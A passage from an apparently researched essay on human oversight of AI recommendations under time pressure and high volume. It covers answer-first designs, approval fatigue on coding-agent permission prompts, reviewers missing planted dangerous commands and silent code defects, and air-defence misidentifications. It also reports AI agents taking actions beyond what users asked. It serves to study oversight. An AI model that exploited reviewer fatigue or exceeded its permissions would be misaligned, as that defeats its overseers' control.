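| No AI, timers | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice-first, timers | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Answer-first, timers | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Whether the advice came before or after people's own answers made little difference without timers. With timers, acceptance of bad advice rose by 18 points in the advice-first group (p = 0.008), which also became 14 seconds faster per alien than the answer-first group. Average scores remained close. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues fits this pattern, since the AI's estimate was on the screen from the start and the experts relied on it more under the countdown.

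When cases are waiting in a queue, showing the advice first may be better despite the extra overreliance, because it is faster. At the speeds in the table, a person under time pressure would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice-first help and 22 with answer-first help. Multiplying by the average scores gives about 22 points with advice-first help and 17 with answer-first help. The person with advice-first help would also accept about seven bad recommendations, compared with four. The scores already count those as lost points, so the answer-first design would be better only if each extra bad acceptance did further harm worth more than about 1.7 correct treatments. That is plausible in medicine, but less so in sorting customer complaints. An operator with only one case to decide benefits from the higher speed only if the delay itself does harm.

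Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the shift, accepting more bad advice than most, tended to do so in the second half too. One group received a random mixture of both kinds of help. Under time pressure, the people in this group who overrelied scored 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first and 55% when the advice came first. The other participants scored about the same either way, and were faster when the advice came first.

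This suggests delaying the advice only for people who tend to over-rely on it, and only on hard cases. The analysis was exploratory, though, and a designer would have to identify those people from their past decisions, because personality questions predicted overreliance only weakly. That is difficult in workplaces where no one finds out which recommendations were wrong.

### Which answer stands when time runs out

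In an answer-first decision, people give their own answer and then consider the AI's suggestion. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the time allowed for each stage separately while people solved spatial puzzles and estimated quantities. Shortening the first stage had different effects on the two kinds of task. In the second stage, people were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. Those who run out of time may simply keep their own answer.

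A small extension of the earlier algebra shows what follows from this. As before, *h* is the operator's accuracy alone and *p* the system's, but *s* is now the share of disagreements in which the operator switches to the system's answer, whether or not the system is right. If the operator always has time for the second stage, then

final accuracy = *h* + *s*(*p* − *h*).

If time runs out before the second stage in a share *q* of cases, the operator's own answer is final in those cases, and the last term shrinks to (1 − *q*)*s*(*p* − *h*). Suppose the operator is right 65% of the time and switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements.

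| True accuracy of the system | System's answer always stands | Answer-first, enough time | Answer-first, half of second stages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 56% | 60.5% |

Answering before seeing the advice lowers this operator's accuracy by 10 points when the system works well and raises it by 6 points when the system fails. Time pressure on the second stage increases both effects. A designer who expects the system to be right nine times out of ten would therefore need a strong reason to have operators answer first, such as a risk of undetected failure or some mistakes doing far more harm than others.

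Hua and colleagues' answer-first face-matching experiment gives a rough idea of *s* in practice. At all three viewing times, participants gained about half the accuracy they could have gained by always adopting the system's answer. However, they did not have to hurry through the second stage.

### A failing system and 48 doctors

By this reasoning, an answer-first design should help most when a system breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in a trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, and found no such benefit. They asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

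Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave an answer, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer. Participants had no deadline and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

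Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants were less accurate than the AI alone, so they must have overruled some of its correct recommendations. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the answer-first group's initial answers.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a participant's accuracy equaled their override rate. The advice-first group overrode 65% of the recommendations and the answer-first group overrode 52%.

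That gap is weaker evidence than it looks. With 24 people per group and the large individual differences the paper reports, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.09, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for the answer-first group to a 27-point disadvantage. The paper's significant result was that the difference between the groups varied across the four blocks (p = 0.037). Over the whole trial, the two groups were about equally accurate. The trial gives good reason to doubt that answering first reliably protects against a failing system, but it doesn't establish that answering first does harm.

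The answer-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, but participants became less confident in them. This confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

Given what the participants had been told, this was a reasonable mistake. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time, or 3:1 odds, and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, or 24:1. When they disagree, the odds are 8:1 that the AI is right, and the doctor should accept its answer. Answering first gives the doctor an independent opinion, but no reason to prefer it to the answer of a system with a better reputation.

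The number of disagreements was a better clue than any single disagreement. If that doctor's errors are independent of the system's, the doctor should disagree with a 96% accurate system on about 27% of cases, and with a system that is always wrong on 75%. Over ten recordings, that means about three disagreements in the first case and seven or eight in the second. But few participants seem to have concluded that the system had become less reliable. Only six of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and only 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

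An answer-first design at least records every disagreement, so a hospital could track the rate with software even if individual doctors don't notice it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions than physicians treating patients under time pressure. Because this monitoring happens outside the decision window, it could catch a system that has been failing for a week, but not the first wrong recommendation.

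### How long a separate judgement takes

For the alien doctors under time pressure, answering first added 14 seconds to a 41-second decision. Hypothesis-driven support, a related design, may add even more time. In this design, the AI helps people weigh evidence for and against possible answers instead of recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with this support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations.

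The extra 20 seconds did not make people significantly more accurate, but may have kept their standards of evidence steadier. People who received recommendations needed less evidence than the control group to give a positive answer, while people with hypothesis-driven support did not differ significantly from the control group. A steadier standard matters if positive answers lead to something drastic, such as surgery, but many operators don't have an extra 20 seconds.

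When operators have only a few seconds to decide, asking them to answer before they see the AI's advice is practical mainly for judgements they can make at a glance, as in luggage screening. An operator who has to read a chart or work through rules won't reach their own answer in time. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait would use up all the available time.

Answering first adds almost no time when the operator can see the case before the system has finished its analysis, because they can form a judgement while they wait. The same applies when a problem develops over minutes and the recommendation arrives only at the end. In both situations, the designer can ask for the operator's view early, so that only the second stage has to fit inside the decision window.

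### Explanations take time to read

An explanation could help the operator check a recommendation faster by showing where to look. It could also give a hurried person more to read, or make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how much time explanations added in a task where people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Compared with a bare suggestion, people took 1.9 times as long over their final decision when the AI highlighted the features that had mattered most, 3.2 times as long when it showed their importance in a bar chart, and 4 times as long when it described them in text.

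People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed, perhaps because they skimmed explanations that supported what they already thought. If so, answering first helps people decide which explanations to read closely, and an operator who sees the advice first has no disagreement to prompt a closer reading.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether displaying more information can make up for having less time to decide. Participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting an aid's advice within either 25 or 12 seconds. In such studies, a more "transparent" display adds the reasons for a recommendation, and sometimes its expected results, to the recommendation itself.

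A fuller, more transparent display made people's use of the aid more accurate. People who had 12 seconds used the aid less accurately than people who had 25, and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

Transparency doesn't always slow people down. In pooled results from a series of experiments with the same kind of vehicle task, fuller displays made decisions faster and more accurate, although some of the individual experiments found no gain in accuracy. These results may differ from those for the bar charts and text because of what the displays contain. An operator choosing a vehicle needs details such as its speed and fuel, and showing them next to the recommendation saves the operator from searching for them. A description of which features influenced a model gives the operator more to take in, and the operator still has to examine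 the case.

Time pressure can also cancel the benefit of an explanation. In one online experiment, people judged whether reviews were genuine or fake, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Explanations written by a language model initially made people who had been wrong switch to correct advice more often, and people who had been right resist wrong advice more often. These benefits disappeared when the researchers imposed a 30-second limit. Explanations that highlighted individual words did no better under the limit.

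Some designers leave the explanation incomplete on purpose. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI's incorrect suggestions. The method depends on people working out the missing part themselves, so it probably takes more time than a hurried operator has.

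An operator with only a few seconds to decide probably has time only for an explanation they can check at a glance, such as a mark on the suspicious part of an image or the one gauge reading that supports shutting down an engine. Even these explanations can mislead, because they direct attention to the evidence for the recommendation, and the operator may miss contrary evidence elsewhere. In the engine-fire study, the useful information was on the gauges for the other engine.

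### Raising the stakes

Designers usually can't change how much harm a wrong decision does, but they can show operators which decisions matter most, or attach rewards and penalties to them. Shaw and Nave's participants overrode twice as many wrong answers when they received pay and immediate feedback, but they had no deadline.

*The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* describes a version of the vehicle task in which some decisions carried a higher financial risk than others. Participants could check the aid's advice with a calculator, but using it incurred a small penalty. When the risk was higher, they used the calculator more, rejected more of the incorrect advice and reported a higher workload.

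People took more care when mistakes mattered more, as they should. But this extra care depended on having a way to check the advice and enough time to use it. Greater transparency also made people check less without making their decisions more accurate, which suggests that some of them treated the explanation as a substitute for the calculator. If a designer adds both a high-risk warning and a detailed explanation, the explanation may undo part of the warning's effect.

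The experiment with fake reviews also tested financial pressure by presenting people's pay as something they could lose. People then spent 40% longer on their first answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The effect on how well they used the advice depended on the type of explanation. With highlighted words, people at risk of losing money accepted more of the right advice and resisted wrong advice about as well as before. With explanations from a language model, they did worse at both.

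The 30-second limit was more consistently harmful. It slightly lowered accuracy, and people generally became worse both at accepting right advice and at resisting wrong advice. The researchers attribute this to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant described going along with it on the timed reviews. But heavier reliance alone should have made people accept more of the right advice. They seem instead to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. An early version of the paper reported that pressure improved people's use of advice, but later versions report mostly harm, so summaries based on the early version are out of date.

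Participants in that experiment usually had time to spare within the 30 seconds. The visible limit seems to have made them rush anyway, much as the alien doctors kept rushing after their timers were gone. If operators have more time than they tend to assume, a designer might improve their decisions by making the countdown less prominent, but this would be dangerous if they then missed the real deadline.

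Higher stakes make people want to check more but don't give them more time to do it. A 40% increase in decision time would turn five seconds into seven, and an operator with only five seconds can't take the extra two. The operator can still change how much evidence they require before accepting a recommendation that would have serious consequences if wrong. Operators can settle on a rule for this in training, such as aborting whenever two instruments disagree, so that they don't spend decision time on it.

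## Approving recommendations at high volume

An operator can be short of time even when no single decision has a deadline. Someone who approves an AI coding agent's commands may be free to spend ten minutes on any one, but other requests pile up while they do. The operator has an average of 36 seconds per request at 100 requests an hour, and nine seconds at 400. If the operator spends half of each hour on other work, these averages fall to 18 and 4.5 seconds.

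Unlike a countdown, a queue lets the operator choose which requests to spend time on. If 400 requests arrive in an hour and a proper check takes one minute, the operator can check 60 of them, or 15%, and approve the rest unread. When wrong requests look just like right ones, the operator will catch at most about 15% of the errors. If something on the screen helps the operator pick 60 requests that include half of the wrong ones, the operator can catch as many as half of the errors in the same hour.

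### Why checks get shorter

If one request in 200 is wrong and a 36-second check catches half of the wrong ones, the operator will catch, on average, one error per 400 checks, which take four hours. Shorter checks are sensible if a wrong approval takes ten minutes to undo, but not if it deletes a company's customer records. The operator's daily experience is much the same in both cases, because hours pass between the errors they catch. A missed error may not be discovered for days, so it doesn't prompt longer checks either.

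Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One participant described examining the system's work at first, then said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

A rare wrong request is also hard to spot. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial AI agents show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An operator can easily read the command in nine seconds but would need much longer to read the script.

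### When rejecting takes more work

When an operator rejects a recommendation, finding a better answer also takes time from other requests in the queue. If that takes three minutes, an operator with 400 requests an hour loses the time for 20 of them.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of requiring corrections in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions, but the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Half of the workers only had to mark the wrong figures, and the other half also had to enter the correct ones. The analysis covered the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

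Workers who had to supply corrections marked fewer figures as wrong, accepting more of the AI's errors but also rejecting fewer of its correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for workers' characteristics and time on the task. Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in rejections to people avoiding effort. Some workers may instead have looked for the right figure, as the task required, and found that the AI had already given it.

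The experiment only weakly supports the idea that people spend less time checking as they come to trust a system. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, but everyone saw the same three tables first, and people also get faster with practice. They judged the AI's later figures equally well whether its first three were all right or all wrong.

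Workers spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds respectively. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect, unlike the combination of pay and immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment.

### Loss of vigilance and alarm fatigue

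The approver in these examples loses vigilance because almost everything they review is fine. Alarm fatigue, by contrast, comes from frequent false warnings. For example, if most of a hospital's software warnings about drug interactions turn out not to matter, doctors learn to dismiss them and may dismiss one that does. A clinician quoted in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said of a sepsis alert, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

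Alarm fatigue leads to under-reliance because people reject correct warnings, while loss of vigilance leads to over-reliance. More accurate warnings give doctors a reason to read them, but a more accurate coding agent gives its operator even less reason to check its work.

Permission prompts for AI agents can cause both problems at once, because each prompt is both a recommendation to run a command and a kind of warning about it. The commands are nearly always harmless, so the prompts nearly always interrupt the user for nothing. Developers call the result "approval fatigue".

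Clinical alerts have the longest record of override rates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these alerts clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts.

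These override rates don't prove that clinicians had stopped reading. At that medical centre, someone with perfect judgement would have overridden about 92% of the alerts, more than the median override rate of 87% elsewhere. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified clinical decision. It recommends that managers also track response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

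An increase in overrides as alerts multiply would be better evidence of fatigue, but it can have other causes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on their own reports. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, each additional alert about a painkiller raised the likelihood of an override. But some of the repeat alerts concerned refills, and a doctor has good reason to dismiss a warning about a drug that the patient already tolerates.

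The same ambiguity affects software that learns from past overrides. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* describes a machine-learning program that predicted with 91% to 96% accuracy which alerts clinicians would override. Suppressing those alerts would remove many useless ones, along with any useful ones that clinicians dismiss out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that use past approvals to set future permissions, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

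### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, and rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for changes.

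Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with a loss of vigilance. But testers who click through prompts quickly may also see more of them, so the later group could have included more careless people. More than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Developers might be more careful with their own projects.

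Anthropic was making a case for its own product, an automated check that reviews commands in place of the user. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

People can do much better at a similar pace. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action spent 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds per action. They blocked 60% of the unwanted actions and allowed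 94% of the necessary ones.

This suggests that a fast pace alone doesn't explain the 13.6%. Yan's participants had plain-language descriptions to read, and more than a third of the requests were unwanted, so checking often turned up something to reject. If anything, the 60% understates how well they spotted harmful requests, because some of the unwanted actions were mild. For example, most people who approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight probably didn't mind it.

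Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Another group set rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant could take without asking, which it had to ask about, and which it could never take. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because people in the rules group saw only the actions their rules required the assistant to ask about, and Yan recruited some of them later without random assignment.

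Experienced developers also report approving actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said this. More than two thirds of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce.

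Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

Some users stop approving actions altogether. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, human review was a factor in 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of those, the agent acted without prompting the user, and in 31, the prompts didn't tell the user enough.

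### Checks that miss the defect

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how a person can check an agent's work and still miss an error. Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check in the other two despite containing a "silent" defect. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

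The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though the longer time includes fixing it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did some checking beyond the automatic check. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, and they recognised it in 30 of those. Many of the other checks, such as running the supplied example again, had little chance of revealing the defect. A company that logged only whether its programmers had tested the code would record a review in nearly every case.

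A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If one success is enough to make people relax, an operator whose system is right 199 times out of 200 will rarely be on alert.

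### Does oversight erode the overseer's abilities?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the current design of agents makes people worse at supervising them ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They say that users' attention fades as they answer one prompt after another, and that over a longer period, people who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because the operator is least prepared to step in when the automation fails.

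Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour summaries that are easy to skim, and users will then check even less.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, with the limits already described. The case for lasting loss of skill is based largely on people's own reports and on research into other uses of AI and automation. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing silent defects. Their participants fixed 28% of defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. A small study of one session can't rule out a decline over months, but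 it suggests that feedback can make people better overseers.

Some evidence suggests that reliance can become a habit. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which assistance that gave direct answers made people rely on it more over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The feedback loop, however, remains a hypothesis.

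Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives users something to evaluate, whereas users of an agent are asked to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they may not have followed, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some evidence for adaptation. New users let the coding agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. However, users who no longer approve each step must interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions could rise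 even if people were watching no more closely than before.

### What would settle the argument

The strongest reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that high approval rates are correct when most requests are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts, more than Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic's usage study found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At 400 requests an hour, that would be about three, and an operator who reviewed only those would have almost 19 minutes for each. But the operator would need a reliable way to identify these actions, and some reversible actions do serious damage before anyone reverses them.

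A 97% approval rate is not a sign of failure, but quick approval is justified only if people slow down for the dangerous requests, and Anthropic's testers mostly didn't. Few employers collect the data needed to tell whether operators with real responsibilities do.

| Measurement | If quick approvals reflect good judgement | If operators have stopped checking |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | Most of the harmful ones, even late in a shift | Few, or fewer as requests accumulate |
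| Review time | Longer for risky or complex requests | Short for everything |
| Later audit of randomly chosen approvals | Few costly errors | Costly errors that a careful reader would have caught |
| Skill at the task without AI, after months of approving | Steady | Falling |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and tracking review times. An employer could learn more by randomly assigning operators to 100 or 400 requests an hour and planting the same errors in both queues. That would separate the effect of volume from differences between the people in busy and quiet jobs.

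The planted errors would have to be rare, because frequent ones would make checking more worthwhile than usual and so overstate the operator's normal catch rate. At 400 requests an hour, planting an error in one of every 200 requests would give 80 in a 40-hour week, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. At one in 1,000, the same precision would take five weeks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Operators might then learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

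## Air defence and military targeting

Air-defence crews often have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, and either firing or holding fire by mistake can kill people. Military inquiries have reconstructed several of these decisions in detail, including what was on the crews' screens and what contrary evidence they could have checked.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that uses radar and interceptor missiles to defend against aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook two allied aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three people.

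On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew fired on a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. The crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should have returned a coded reply, but got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

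The crew had little other evidence. The Tornado's IFF system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

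The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a missile, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

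Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to the official summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled its path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated the procedures for preparing to launch.

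Agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. If one battery's report favours "missile" by 9:1, a second, equally strong and independent report raises the odds to 81:1. But if both batteries use the same software and the plane's flight path triggers the same error in both, the odds stay at 9:1. The summary doesn't give the cause of the batteries' error, so it is unclear how independent their reports were.

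### Why a rare error became likely

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

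With so many friendly flights, a worrying share of even a very accurate classifier's missile warnings will be false. Suppose it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. It would give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so only 69% of its warnings would be right. There were actually far more chances for error, because up to 60 or so Patriot units could each observe many of the flights.

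Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which nine hit missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so the decision to fire was right 82% of the time. The count excludes false classifications that crews declined to act on, so it doesn't measure how well crews caught errors.

Hawley, who studied the Patriot shootdowns for the Army Research Laboratory, traces them to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operators' training never covered this. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. As designers automated more of the system, the operator's job changed from controlling it to supervising it, but training did not change to match. Hawley warns against blaming crews too much for doing what the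 Army had taught them.

The crews' errors look like automation bias, but they also come close to the exception Jovchevski and colleagues make for an unreasonable workload. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, poor communications and no warning that the classification was unreliable. A better estimate of the system's accuracy would have given them a reason to wait. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, but noted that heavy missile attacks would require the same largely automatic operation that worked so badly here.

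A similar error occurred more than 20 years later. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that on 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had been under attack and had shot down two anti-ship missiles and two attack drones. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a friendly aircraft's track that had earlier been misidentified as an anti-ship missile. As in Iraq, the presence of real missiles made the misidentification easier to believe.

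### The Vincennes and correct data

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracks and other information on its crew's displays. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened.

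| Time before the order to fire | Aircraft's distance (nautical miles) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 47 | The ship's radar detected the airliner soon after takeoff |
| 4 minutes | 40 | The crew heard a report that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 3 minutes | 28 | The captain told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 2 minutes | 20 | The captain held fire as the aircraft climbed through 10,000 feet |
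| 20 to 30 seconds | 12 to 15 | An operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing. In the minutes before, the Vincennes was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel over. General Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

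The F-14 report began with a reading from the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but the equipment also picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the equipment set to the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used, and it did not follow a moving target automatically, so it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label in the ship's system. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the label.

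The false report of a descent is harder to explain, because the operator who made it had a display that showed the aircraft climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser accepted the operator's reports and passed them on, although a glance at his own console would have shown the same climb. The adviser later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had proved reliable. Medical experts on the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress misperceive information that conflicts with what they expect.

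The crew also had a message giving the flight's scheduled departure time, but the flight left 27 minutes late. The airliner was inside a civilian air corridor, but three or four miles from the centre line, which the captain thought was unusual. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what his crew told him.

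Senior officers, who were judging the conduct of their own forces, disagreed about whether the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought that the last report "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that it probably wasn't, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had several other reasons to fire. The captain was already planning to fire when the descent was first mentioned, which supports Crowe. But he had held fire at 20 miles, so a correct report might have made him wait again.

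The investigation contradicts the claim in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, and the F-14 label in the system was the crew's own. The crew had correct altitude data and a civilian IFF code, but no correct recommendation to override.

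The radar data were accurate, and the fatal mistakes spread mostly through spoken reports, so the case is also weak evidence of blind trust in a computer. The adviser's error resembled automation bias, but the confident statements he accepted without checking, some of them shouted, came from colleagues.

### Petrov's doubts

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983, is the best-known example of an operator who rejected a high-confidence warning. The evidence comes largely from interviews he gave years later, including to The Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, so it is less reliable than the data tapes from the Vincennes.

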